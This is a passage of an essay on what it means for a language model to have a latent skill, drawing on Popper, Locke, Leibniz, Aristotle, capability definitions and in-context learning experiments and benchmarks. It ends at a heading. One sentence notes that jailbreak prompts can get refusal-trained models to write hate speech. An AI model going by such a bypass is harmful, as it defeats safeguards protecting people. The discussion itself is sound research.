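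People who deny that a model has a skill can explain away every success by saying that the prompt supplied the skill. Lu and colleagues come close to this when they attribute success after five examples to in-context learning rather than to an inherent ability. If people who call the skill latent can also explain away every failure, no experiment can settle the dispute.

The claim "no prompt works" is easier to test than "some prompt works", because a single successful prompt refutes it. It becomes untestable only if its defenders can disqualify any prompt that succeeds.

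Popper was familiar with this kind of move. *Falsifiability* lists several ways to protect a theory from unwelcome results, such as questioning the experimenter's reliability, and calls them conventionalist stratagems. Popper accepts that such doubts are sometimes justified, as they often are with prompts. But he holds that scientists should either accept a repeatable experiment or answer it with a counter-experiment, and that they can disregard a mere appeal to derivations that someone might discover later. By this standard, critics could blame a study's prompt only if they had found a better one.

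Lewandowski and colleagues are more cautious than their principle requires, acknowledging that the necessary prompt may be long and have little structure, and that computational complexity limits what people can elicit in practice. Some of the claims they criticize are also narrower than "no prompt works", such as the claim that language models cannot correct errors in their own reasoning without external feedback. A prompt that pointed out the errors would be external feedback, so its success wouldn't count against that claim.

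### Locke, Leibniz and the veins in the marble

John Locke made a very similar argument about the human mind in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He was attacking the view that people are born with certain principles stamped on their minds, such as "What is, is", and he pointed out that young children show no sign of knowing them. A defender might answer that the principles are in children's minds but the children are unaware of them. Locke replied that if a person has never been conscious of a truth, it can be "in the mind" only in the sense that the mind is capable of knowing it. In that sense, every truth that people come to know is innate, and so are truths that they could have learned but never did. Locke wrote that anyone who uses "innate" this way "says nothing different from those who deny innate principles".

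Locke made the same objection to the idea that innate truths are those people discover once they can reason. By that definition, every theorem in mathematics would be innate, along with the axioms. His main complaint is that "innate" no longer distinguishes some truths from others, since truths must "all be innate or all adventitious", meaning acquired from outside.

In a preface to a later edition, Locke answered a critic named Lowde, whose view resembles modern accounts of prompting. Lowde held that the soul "exerts" its innate notions only with help from the senses and "some previous cultivation". Locke replied that until this happens, the mind has nothing of these notions "but a capacity to know them".

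Leibniz responded to Locke point by point in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue from the early 1700s (modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2005). He first argues that a mind can contain things it isn't aware of, since memory stores a great deal that people aren't thinking about. He then accepts Locke's consequence for one class of truths. He says all of arithmetic and geometry is innate, and cites Plato's story of Socrates leading a child to difficult truths just by asking questions. But he says truths that depend on the senses, such as the fact that sweet is not bitter, are not innate, so the word "innate" still excludes something.

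Leibniz's best-known reply is a comparison with marble. A uniform block contains the figure of Hercules only in the sense that a sculptor could carve it, or any other figure, from the block. If a block's veins already outline Hercules, the block is more inclined to take his shape than any other. Hercules is then "in a way innate in it", although exposing and polishing the veins still takes a lot of work. Leibniz contrasts this disposition with a bare capacity, like that of wax to take any shape.

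A universal interpreter is like the uniform block, since the prompt alone determines whether it runs a program that wins at chess or one that always loses. The pre-trained model that reasoned much better after just two fixed tokens is more like the veined block. This suggests a comparative meaning for "latent", in which a skill is latent when the weights favour it so strongly that the prompt doesn't have to spell it out. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a view on which a model has a capability for addition if some circuit inside it can perform addition, whether or not the circuit is active. On this view, researchers could look for capabilities directly inside the model.

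Leibniz's reply leaves some problems unsolved. He gives no way to measure how strongly a block favours a shape, and he believes no surface is perfectly uniform, so every block must favour some shapes a little. He also approves of a broad sense of "innate" that covers any truth derivable from basic innate knowledge, however hard the derivation, so he concedes Locke's point about theorems. If we used "latent" this way for a universal system, the word would again cover every computable skill.

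Leibniz is more helpful when he argues that people can learn what is already innate in them. The character who speaks for Locke assumes that whatever people learn is not innate. Leibniz replies that people have to learn arithmetic even though its truths are already in them. If he is right, a model's need for examples doesn't by itself show that it lacked the skill before seeing them.

### Replies to the two arguments

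One could accept the interpreter argument's conclusion and still use the word "latent", on the grounds that a trivial truth is still true. This reply is correct, and the trivial truth also refutes anyone who thinks that a language model under extended decoding could never show some computable skill. But researchers call skills latent to explain why a prompt worked, or to warn that a model may be more dangerous than it looks, and a fact that is equally true of a random network doesn't help with either. If "latent" meant only this, the 90 extra prompts in *Learned but Not Expressed* would have been unnecessary.

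Another reply is that premise 2 of the interpreter argument is false because real models have finite context windows. This is correct under ordinary decoding, where a model is only a finite automaton. The claim that a skill is latent is then no longer trivial, but it is hardly any easier to test, because even a finite window allows far more prompts than anyone could try.

Even with a finite window, a model that reliably followed written programs would have a prompt for every skill whose program and intermediate steps fit in that window. Extended decoding removes this limit, but premise 2 is then true of the model together with its loop and growing string. A skill that is latent in this combination need not be latent in the weights. The learner argument does not depend on universality or window size, so it is unaffected.

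A more successful reply is that people who call a skill latent tacitly mean that a *modest* prompt, such as a plain request, would bring it out. This challenges premise 1 of the interpreter argument, because universality guarantees only that some prompt will work, and that prompt may be a complete program in an obscure code. It also challenges premise 3 of the learner argument, because a skill that appears only after long instruction would no longer count as latent.

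*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* has a notation that makes this kind of restriction explicit:

f|_A ≈ g

A claim that a model has a capability covers a stated set of inputs, such as plain English requests to sort up to 20 names. If the model fails on the majority of a few hundred such requests, we can reject the claim for that set.

Defining "modest" in general is harder, because a limit on length is not enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ different prompts of 50 tokens, so nobody could check whether one of them works by trying them all. A short prompt can also contain the answer, as "Reply with the word Paris" does when the question is about the capital of France. A prompt that looks simple may have taken a long search to find. A useful definition therefore has to limit how much information the prompt gives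 the model and how much effort it takes to find, as well as its length.

Researchers also have to choose these limits before they see the results. If they allow a wider range of prompts after every failure, they are just blaming the prompt again. *Falsifiability* permits scientists to change their definitions but requires them to treat the result as a new theory and test it from scratch.

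## Having a skill, being able to acquire one, and succeeding when one tries

The word "latent" would also exclude more if researchers used it only for skills a model already has, not for skills it could acquire. Philosophers have long studied this difference in people, and some of their distinctions also apply to language models.

### Two kinds of potential

Aristotle drew the distinction in *De Anima* ("On the Soul"), a work from the fourth century BC that Classics in the History of Psychology has online in J. A. Smith's translation. His example is knowledge of grammar. He says we can call someone "a knower" in three senses:

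1. The person has not learned grammar but, being human, could learn it.
2. The person has learned grammar but isn't using it at the moment.
3. The person is using it, for example to recognize a particular letter A.

For Aristotle, only someone using the knowledge is a knower in the fullest sense. Someone who could learn it and someone who has learned it but isn't using it are both potential knowers. He remarks that these two stages of potentiality have no separate names, but scholars now call them *first potentiality* and *second potentiality*.

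Getting from the first stage to the second takes instruction. Someone at the second stage can use the knowledge at will, as long as nothing external prevents it. Aristotle thinks it is absurd to say that builders are altered when they use their skill to build a house. He also thinks we shouldn't use the word "teaching" for whatever leads people to use knowledge they already have.

Locke objected that "innate" would cover everything people could ever learn. His objection applies to first potentiality, the ability to acquire a skill. Saying that someone has reached second potentiality, which means already having the skill, is informative because most people who could learn Finnish haven't.

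A language model can't use its knowledge at will, since it produces nothing until it receives some text. If every prompt counted as instruction, no model would have second potentiality, a skill already acquired but not in use, for anything. But Aristotle says an animal is born with sight in the same way that a grammarian has grammar, even though it can't see until there is something outside it to see. This suggests that a short request can set off a skill without teaching it.

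### French, an invented language and a rule table

Consider three models:

- One translates a sentence into French when a user asks it to.
- One can translate into an invented language, but only with a grammar and word list for that language in its prompt.
- One has a complete rule table in its prompt and applies it, as Llama 4 did with the 1,857 rules of its Lag system.

The model that translates into French has second potentiality. Pre-training did the teaching, and the prompt only says what to do.

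With the invented language, the weights alone have first potentiality, and reading the grammar is a kind of learning. The model can translate one sentence after another while the grammar stays in the prompt, but it loses the skill when the user starts a new conversation. In the *Categories* (Internet Classics Archive translation), Aristotle distinguishes a "habit", such as knowledge, which is lasting and hard to dislodge, from a "disposition", such as being warm, which changes easily. He says that people who don't retain what they learn have only a disposition towards knowledge.

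Aristotle is unsure whether learning changes the learner. In *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*, Bowin (2012) interprets learning as a process that preserves the ability it develops, since someone who has learned grammar still belongs to a species that can learn it. This fits in-context learning well, because a model that learns one language from a prompt keeps the same weights and is just as able to learn a different language from the next prompt.

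The rule table fits Aristotle's three senses less easily, because none of them obviously covers someone who gets the right answer by following another person's instructions at every step. Llama 4 already had the skill of looking up rules, but running a chess program this way would not be evidence that it knew chess or could learn it.

### General and specific abilities

Modern philosophers of action draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates it with a trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and ball. She has the *specific* ability to serve because nothing prevents her from serving. If she is miles from a court without a racket, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the *general* ability she got from training and practice. Similarly, a model that has learned French but has no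 request to answer has the general ability to translate but not the specific one.

If the grammar of the invented language is missing equipment, like the racket, rather than something like training, the model had the general ability to translate the language all along. The encyclopedia credits Kadri Vihvelin with a further distinction. *Narrow* abilities depend only on an agent's internal make-up, while *wide* abilities also depend on its surroundings. Two copies of the same weights have the same narrow abilities, but if only one has the grammar in its prompt, only that one has the wide ability to translate the language. Universal computation is likewise a wide ability of Llama 4, because it requires a decoding loop and a string that can grow, as well as the weights.

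Whether we say that someone "can" do something also depends on which facts we consider. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) says that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because he has a suitable larynx and nervous system and the ape doesn't. He then says that he can't speak Finnish, because he has never learned it. The two statements are consistent, since the second takes more facts into account. Some disputes about latent skills may be of this kind, with one side considering only the weights and the other also considering the current prompt.

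On Lewis's account, something can happen if it is compatible with the relevant facts. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes this to mean logical compatibility and objects that it allows too much. There is no logical contradiction in an ape with an ordinary larynx speaking Finnish, or in Garrett speaking it without having learned it. The interpreter argument has a similar weakness, since it requires only that a suitable prompt exist for a model to have an ability. Having a skill seems to require a more dependable connection between trying and succeeding.

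### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, base their definition on the connection between ability and trying. Roughly, being able to do something means that the model would reliably succeed if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition.

They begin with a simpler view that they think most researchers hold. On this view, a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions under which it reliably does the task. This is close to the first premise of the interpreter argument, but adds a requirement of reliability. The requirement matters because a program that picks every token at random could produce any text by luck, yet has hardly any significant abilities.

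On the simpler view, a model can also have a skill and fail to show it. Psychologists call the underlying skill *competence* and what people do on a given occasion *performance*. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question, and that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while models may get neither. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that a language model may receive "strawberry" as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so trouble with the word's letters may be more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

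Harding and Sharadin object to the simpler view because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. They imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes when the two shared many words. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

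Their definition therefore adds a condition. A model M can do a task φ if and only if there are background conditions B in which the following holds reliably across different instances of the task:

if the best explanation of M's output is that it is aimed at φ, then M succeeds at φ.

They call the "if" part "trying", without implying that the model has a will or intentions. To test for it, an evaluator changes the input. The output should change when the change matters to the task and stay the same when it doesn't. Suppose a model outputs 57 in response to each of these prompts:

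| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Replace "+" with "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | Output becomes 58 | Output stays 57 | Yes |
| The same question, after an order to output 57 whatever the user asks | Output stays 57 | Output stays 57 | No |
| The same question, after an order to output a random number from 50 to 60 | Output varies at random | Output varies at random | No |

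The evaluator has to choose in advance a test for whether the model is trying. The evaluator then asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and measures success on the rest. If a model refuses 60 sums out of 100 and gets 39 of the other 40 right, the relevant score is 39 out of 40.

### What stays fixed and what can vary

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, so these stay fixed. The prompt, the method of picking tokens, any content filter and even the tokenizer are background conditions that evaluators can vary. When comparing two models, evaluators should test each under the conditions that suit it best.

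The authors admit that this boundary is largely a convention. As a guide, they suggest treating anything that stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model, and say complex surrounding software can create a new model. By this standard, Llama 4 with its decoding loop and permanent rule table is arguably a different model from Llama 4 alone.

To assess what a particular product can do, evaluators should vary only what its users can change, which for a commercial chatbot is usually just the prompt. If a perfect filter blocked all hate speech, the product would be unable to produce it, but the model inside would still have the general ability to do so. Philosophers call this *masking*. For example, a crystal glass stuffed with packaging is still fragile, even though it won't break when someone strikes it.

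The account assigns different roles to different interventions:

- **Worked examples in the prompt** help to get the model to try the intended task instead of another one.
- **Chain-of-thought prompting** raises the chance that the model succeeds when it tries.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** mostly changes how often the model tries. A model that has learned to refuse requests for hate speech can usually still write it, as successful jailbreak prompts show.

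Harding and Sharadin treat any fine-tuned model as a new model, because fine-tuning changes the weights. But if a skill appears after very little fine-tuning, relative to the computation used in the original training, they count this as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest that the computation needed could measure how hard a skill is to bring out.

### A model that never tries

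Definitions of this form have a well-known problem when the "if" part never happens. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man whose morbid aversion to red candy leaves him unable to touch it. The man would succeed in taking a piece if he chose to, but he can't make that choice.

Harding and Sharadin consider a model trained so effectively against hate speech that no prompt could make it try to produce any. We would probably say that it had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. On the simplest logical reading, "if it tries, it succeeds" is true of any program that never tries anything. Defining a skill this way would then give such a program every skill, so the definition would fail to rule anything out for it, just like the definition it was meant to replace.

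They have two safeguards. Evaluators should be wary of a result if the model tried on only a narrow range of questions. The definition can also require that the model has some practically available action that would lead to success. An action is more available the more probability the model assigns to outputs that carry it out. This requirement avoids the problem, but it makes having an ability partly a matter of degree.

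### Trying with a grammar or a rule table

The account gives the expected answer for French, although Harding and Sharadin list translation among the skills their test handles badly. Almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so changes that don't matter are hard to find. An evaluator could partly get around this by rewording the instruction and leaving the sentence unchanged.

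The invented language is a harder case. Without the grammar, a model might respond to a translation request by making up plausible words, in which case it is arguably trying and failing. The grammar then makes the attempt succeed rather than prompting it. The grammar leaves the weights unchanged, so it is a background condition, and the definition requires only that *some* suitable conditions exist. The definition therefore counts first potentiality as ability, since it implies that the model could translate into the language before it received the grammar, and even before anyone had invented the language.

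Harding and Sharadin could avoid this result by asking about a particular use of the model. If users wouldn't normally supply a grammar, evaluators should leave it out, and the model then lacks the ability. But if a company permanently put the grammar in the system prompt, the grammar could count as part of a new model. The account defines trying precisely but is much less precise about which conditions to allow.

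It does exclude prompts that merely give away the answer. If the prompt for 23 + 34 is "Repeat 57", an evaluator can change it to "Repeat 99". The model will output 99, so repeating explains its behaviour better than adding.

A rule table is harder to exclude. Suppose a model adds by working through a table of digit sums in its prompt, with rules for carrying. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording of the question, so it passes the test for trying to add, and it succeeds. Changing an entry in the table would change its answers, but this doesn't show that the model is only following the table. Replacing "add" with "subtract" would also change its answers, and that doesn't show that it can't add. A more informative test is to remove the table and ask for the sum in plain words.

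Under the conditional analysis, a universal system running an addition program counts as trying to add, and it reliably succeeds, so the analysis alone doesn't refute the interpreter argument. The analysis does exclude success through luck, memorized answers or copying.

| Task | What the prompt supplies | Potentiality of the weights alone | Conditional analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into French | The name of the task | Second | Able |
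| Translating into an invented language | The language's words and rules | First | Able, if the grammar is an allowed condition |
| Carrying out a task with a full rule table | Every step of the method | Second for looking up rules; unknown for the task | Able, if the table is an allowed condition |

### When an instruction becomes a lesson

One could object that the line between instructing a model and teaching it is arbitrary. Suppose a user starts with "Translate this into French", then adds a reminder that adjectives usually follow nouns, a list of rare words, some verb tables and eventually a whole grammar. No single addition turns the request into a lesson. Changes to the weights are no easier to divide, since Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. Calling a skill latent would then reflect only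 the speaker's choice of where to draw the line, not a fact about the model.

The distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one is useful even though the line is blurred, because we can compare models without deciding exactly where the line falls. If one model translates a rare language on request and another needs a 200-page grammar to do so, the first has more of the skill in its weights. People who disagree about whether five worked examples remind a model of a skill or train it can still agree that a model that needs five is closer to having the skill than one that needs 5,000.

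The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes abilities as ranging from local ones, such as being able to serve a tennis ball only on a windless day with a good racket, to global ones that hold in many circumstances. It also reports Romy Jaster's view that people have an ability to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. Both ideas are useful without an exact threshold.

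The amount of help a model needs also matters for safety. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon in response to a plain question can help a novice, but if it needs those instructions in the prompt, the user must already have them.

On a graded account, whether a skill is latent has a yes-or-no answer only if someone specifies how much help is allowed. Different measures can also rank the same kinds of help differently. For example, a grammar contains far more information than a two-token opening but may be much easier to find.

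## How general in-context learning is in trained models

The learner argument assumes that a language model's weights implement a learning algorithm. If they do, the next question is how wide a range of tasks the algorithm can learn. A model that could learn only small variations on its training tasks could not learn most skills from examples, however many it was given. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in a large model's training data, so much of the evidence comes from small transformers, whose training tasks researchers can choose.

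### Memorizing, identifying and learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained transformers only to learn from examples. They turned MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, into thousands of tasks. For each task, they scrambled the images by multiplying the pixels of every image by the same table of random numbers, and they shuffled the labels, so that a 7 might be labeled 3. The transformer received a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next image. Its weights stayed fixed during testing.

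What the transformer learned to do depended on the number of training tasks:

| Training tasks | On tasks from training | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Does well from the first image, so examples add nothing | Fails |
| More | Improves as it gets examples | Doesn't improve |
| Many | Improves as it gets examples | Improves as it gets examples |

The last of these behaviours required at least 8,192 tasks and extended to new kinds of image. A transformer trained only on scrambled digits learned to classify scrambled pictures of clothing as well as one trained on pictures of clothing did.

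The transformers in the middle row improved with each example, but only because they were identifying which of their training tasks they had been given. A score that rises with more examples is therefore weak evidence that a language model is a general learner, unless the model can't have seen the task before.

Kirsch and colleagues also found that learning ability depended less on the number of weights than on how much a network could store while processing the examples. An LSTM, an older type of network that compresses its input into a fixed-size vector, labelled 25.4% of digits correctly after 99 examples. The transformer, which can access every example directly, labelled 73.7% correctly.

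Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a simpler problem in which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task has eight hidden numbers, w₁ to w₈. An example consists of eight random inputs and an output:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The transformer gets up to 16 examples and has to predict the output for new inputs. Raventós and colleagues compared it with two ideal methods. One has a list of all the training tasks, checks how well each fits the examples, and averages them accordingly. Nothing can beat this on the training tasks, but it does badly on tasks that aren't on the list. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical technique that estimates the hidden numbers directly:

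ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains the outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression is the best method when the hidden numbers can take any value.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had a list of those tasks. With more, it moved towards ridge regression and began to do well on new tasks. Training on more data from the same tasks pushed the transformer towards acting as if it had the list when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above.

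This is odd, because the training objective always rewards relying on the list of training tasks. The transformer could solve new tasks only because it fell short of the best possible score on its training tasks. Bigger networks needed more training tasks before they could solve new ones, while a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number needed. So a larger model is not automatically a more general learner, at least on this problem.

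The tasks that Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new" differ from the training tasks only in the values of their eight hidden weights. Every task is still a weighted sum, and the experiment gives no evidence that the transformer could learn any other kind of relationship.

### Training on the output of random programs

To get a learner with the widest possible range, one could train a model on every kind of pattern a computer can produce. Such a learner would ideally imitate Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that would have printed the symbols seen so far. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ) and predicts the next symbol by combining the programs' predictions according to these weights. If the true source is a program of N bits, it makes fewer than N mistakes in total. Solomonoff induction isn't computable, so this is consistent with the proof that no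 computable predictor learns every computable sequence.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs for a universal machine with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks to predict the outputs of up to 256 symbols. The networks never received the programs, so the experiment tests learning rather than the ability to carry out instructions.

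Grau-Moya and colleagues found that larger networks predicted better and that sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. They then tested the networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained on program output were slightly more accurate on these tasks. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, transformers failed to generalize on tasks they had otherwise done best at. The researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction. The modest transfer suggests that the networks learned some widely useful patterns, but they are still far from being able to learn everything.

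More training would not necessarily close the gap. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg found in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate what an approximation can cost. Suppose that a predictor's average loss is within η bits of the ideal, and that the shortest program for a particular source has K bits. Its total squared error on that source is then at most on the order of

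K + η · 2^K

For infinitely many sources, some predictor that meets the condition performs this badly. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, the first term is 30 and the second is about a million.

The proof uses a predictor that matches the ideal one except after one rare opening string, where it guesses at random for a while. If that string has a probability of one in a billion, the predictor can guess for a million symbols and still lose no more than a thousandth of a bit on average. But on a source that always starts with that string, it guesses at random every time. When Li and Teng average over sources in proportion to their weights, the extra error is only on the order of η. A learner can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail badly on a rare, complicated task, so its average score is weak evidence about any particular skill that few people have tested.

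### Learning by trial and error

In all of these experiments, the prompt contained correct answers. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to learn from rewards instead. Reinforcement learning normally changes a program's weights to favour actions that earn more reward, but Laskin and colleagues wanted the transformer to improve within its context.

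Their method, algorithm distillation, has two steps:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement-learning program on many tasks and save the whole history of each run, from the clumsy early attempts to the final successes.
2. Train a transformer to predict the next action in these histories, with enough context to cover many attempts.

The actions improve over the course of each history, so the transformer has to predict that improvement to predict the actions accurately. It is then given a new task with its weights frozen, and its own attempts and rewards build up in the context.

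One test was a dark room of 9 × 9 squares with an invisible goal, which the transformer could find only by moving around until it got a reward. In another, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, so there were 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer improved at new tasks without any change to its weights, and needed less experience than the program it had learned from.

When Laskin and colleagues trained the transformer only on the play of finished experts instead of the histories, it did poorly in a test with ten slot machines. Expert play demonstrates a skill but doesn't show how anyone acquired it. In training, the better machines were odd-numbered 95% of the time, but in the test they were even-numbered 95% of the time. A transformer that had only memorized "try the odd ones" would have failed, but the one trained on histories did better than a rival method for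 training in-context learners.

This is good evidence that weights can contain a procedure for learning by trial and error. It is weaker evidence that the procedure is general, because the transformer used in the dark room had been trained on dark rooms.

### The theory that context only identifies a task

These small transformers had training data designed to make them learn from examples. Ordinary text isn't designed for that, and Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of why language models can nevertheless use examples. They assume that pre-training text is a mixture of tasks. To produce a passage, the source picks a hidden task φ and then generates text in the way that φ requires. After a prompt p, a model that has learned this mixture predicts an answer y to a question x with probability

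P(y | p, x) = Σ_φ P(φ | p, x) · P_φ(y | x)

if we ignore a small dependence between the prompt and the question. The examples don't change any P_φ, which describes how each task works. They only change the weight that each task gets. Wies and colleagues prove that the weight of the wrong tasks shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

Suppose a wrong task starts out 1,000 times more probable than the right one, but each example is ten times more likely under the right task. After three examples the two tasks are equally probable, and after six the right task is 1,000 times more probable. A few examples can therefore improve performance greatly even though the model learned the task long before.

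The result holds even with randomly flipped labels in the examples, because the questions alone can identify the task. This fits the earlier finding by Pan and colleagues that models do better than chance with random labels. Their other finding, that large models can learn arbitrary new labels, fits only if "follow whatever labelling the prompt uses" counts as one of the tasks in the mixture.

The theory covers only tasks already in the mixture and leaves new tasks as an open question. It also assumes that every task has probability at least c. Probabilities add up to 1, so there can be at most 1/c tasks. The theory therefore describes a model with a finite list of tasks, like the ideal list method in the regression experiment. The transformer in that experiment was also trained on a finite list, but above the threshold it stopped behaving as if tasks came only from that list. The theory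 rules this out by assuming that pre-training can learn the mixture as accurately as we like.

Identifying a task and learning one are also more alike than they sound. Ridge regression can be described as identifying one task from an infinite "list" that contains every possible set of eight weights. Experiments can test how far a model's list extends beyond its training tasks. If the list contains only those tasks, the examples select a skill the model already had, but if it contains every weighted sum, the model can learn sums that were not in training, though no other kind of task.

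### Invented languages and a grammar book

Language is a more demanding test than regression because the learner must produce structured strings instead of one number. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (*In-Context Language Learning*, 2024) generated random finite automata and used each as the grammar of a small artificial language. Each prompt contained several strings from one language, and the network had to predict how they continued. None of the test languages had appeared in training.

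Transformers did much better than the other types of network. The researchers found attention heads in the transformers that look for earlier places in the prompt where the last few symbols also occurred, and use what came next. The transformers' predictions were close to those of a K-gram model built from the prompt alone. So the transformers did learn new languages, but by a simple method with predictable limits. For example, counting short sequences can't reveal that every opening bracket needs a closing one if the two can be any distance apart.

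In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested large models on translating Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The prompt could include a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a correct translation, the best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

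*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) disputes that a model given a grammar book translates by applying the grammar it has read. The researchers separated the book's translated example sentences from its explanations and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. Fine-tuning a small translation model gave similar results. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

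Both sides agree that the model got something from its prompt that it didn't have before. They disagree about what kind of learner it was. Matching new sentences against translated ones is a narrower ability than turning an abstract rule into correct sentences, and a model with only the narrower one would gain little from a grammar with no examples. (These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may make better use of the explanations.)

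*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that, mathematically, it is, and tests how far it extends while controlling for memorization and the wording of prompts. As the number of examples grew, the choice of model and prompt style mattered less. But accuracy varied a lot between formally similar tasks, and models were sensitive to differences between the examples and the test questions, especially when prompted to reason step by step. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning works but has limited generality. A learner with a firm grasp of the underlying rule should have less trouble when the same kind of rule appears in another form.

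### New material and unfamiliar games in 2026

More recent benchmarks are designed to require information the model doesn't already know. *CL-bench* (2026) gives models long documents that experts wrote for the benchmark or took from obscure fields, then sets tasks that depend on them. The tasks include applying an unfamiliar system of rules, following a procedure, and finding a pattern in data. GPT-5.1, the best model on the benchmark at the time, solved only 0.9% of 1,000 tasks when the documents were removed, so success with the documents is hard to explain as recall.

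When a model fails at a task that requires learning from a supplied document, it usually had the information it needed but didn't use it properly. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 of the requirements that a good answer should meet. It traced 95.5% of them to the task or its document, usually to an explicit statement, and found only 0.4% that the model couldn't have derived. Twelve methods for helping models learn from context gave limited gains over supplying the whole document.

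*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models have to find the information for themselves. It consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. Untrained people solved all of the games. The score for each level compares the number of actions that a person and a model needed:

(human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

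On ARC-AGI-3, a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. One common failure was to understand what a single action did but misunderstand the overall rules of the game.

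By September, the benchmark was nearly solved. The table shows the scores of successive OpenAI models:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the GPT-6 Astra figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the latest figures are from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. In the better setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept notes in its own compact notation on where objects were and how they interacted. Any claim made in the spring that language models could not learn unfamiliar games has since been refuted.

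The two columns differ widely even though the weights are the same. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by four-fifths when it lost the rest of its reasoning. Kirsch and colleagues similarly found that memory matters more than the number of weights. A low score may therefore show only that the model couldn't remember what it had learned.

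High scores may also reflect familiarity with the type of puzzle, because developers can train on similar puzzles once a benchmark's format is public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence of this. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record, but it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less usual way.

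Opus 5 must have recognized the rules of the familiar game, because nobody can learn a game's rules from zero moves. This doesn't show that its other successes were recognition, or that the same is true of GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't tested on Witness in these reports. But it is a reason to measure how much experience a model needs as well as whether it succeeds.

### Why no learner is equally good at everything

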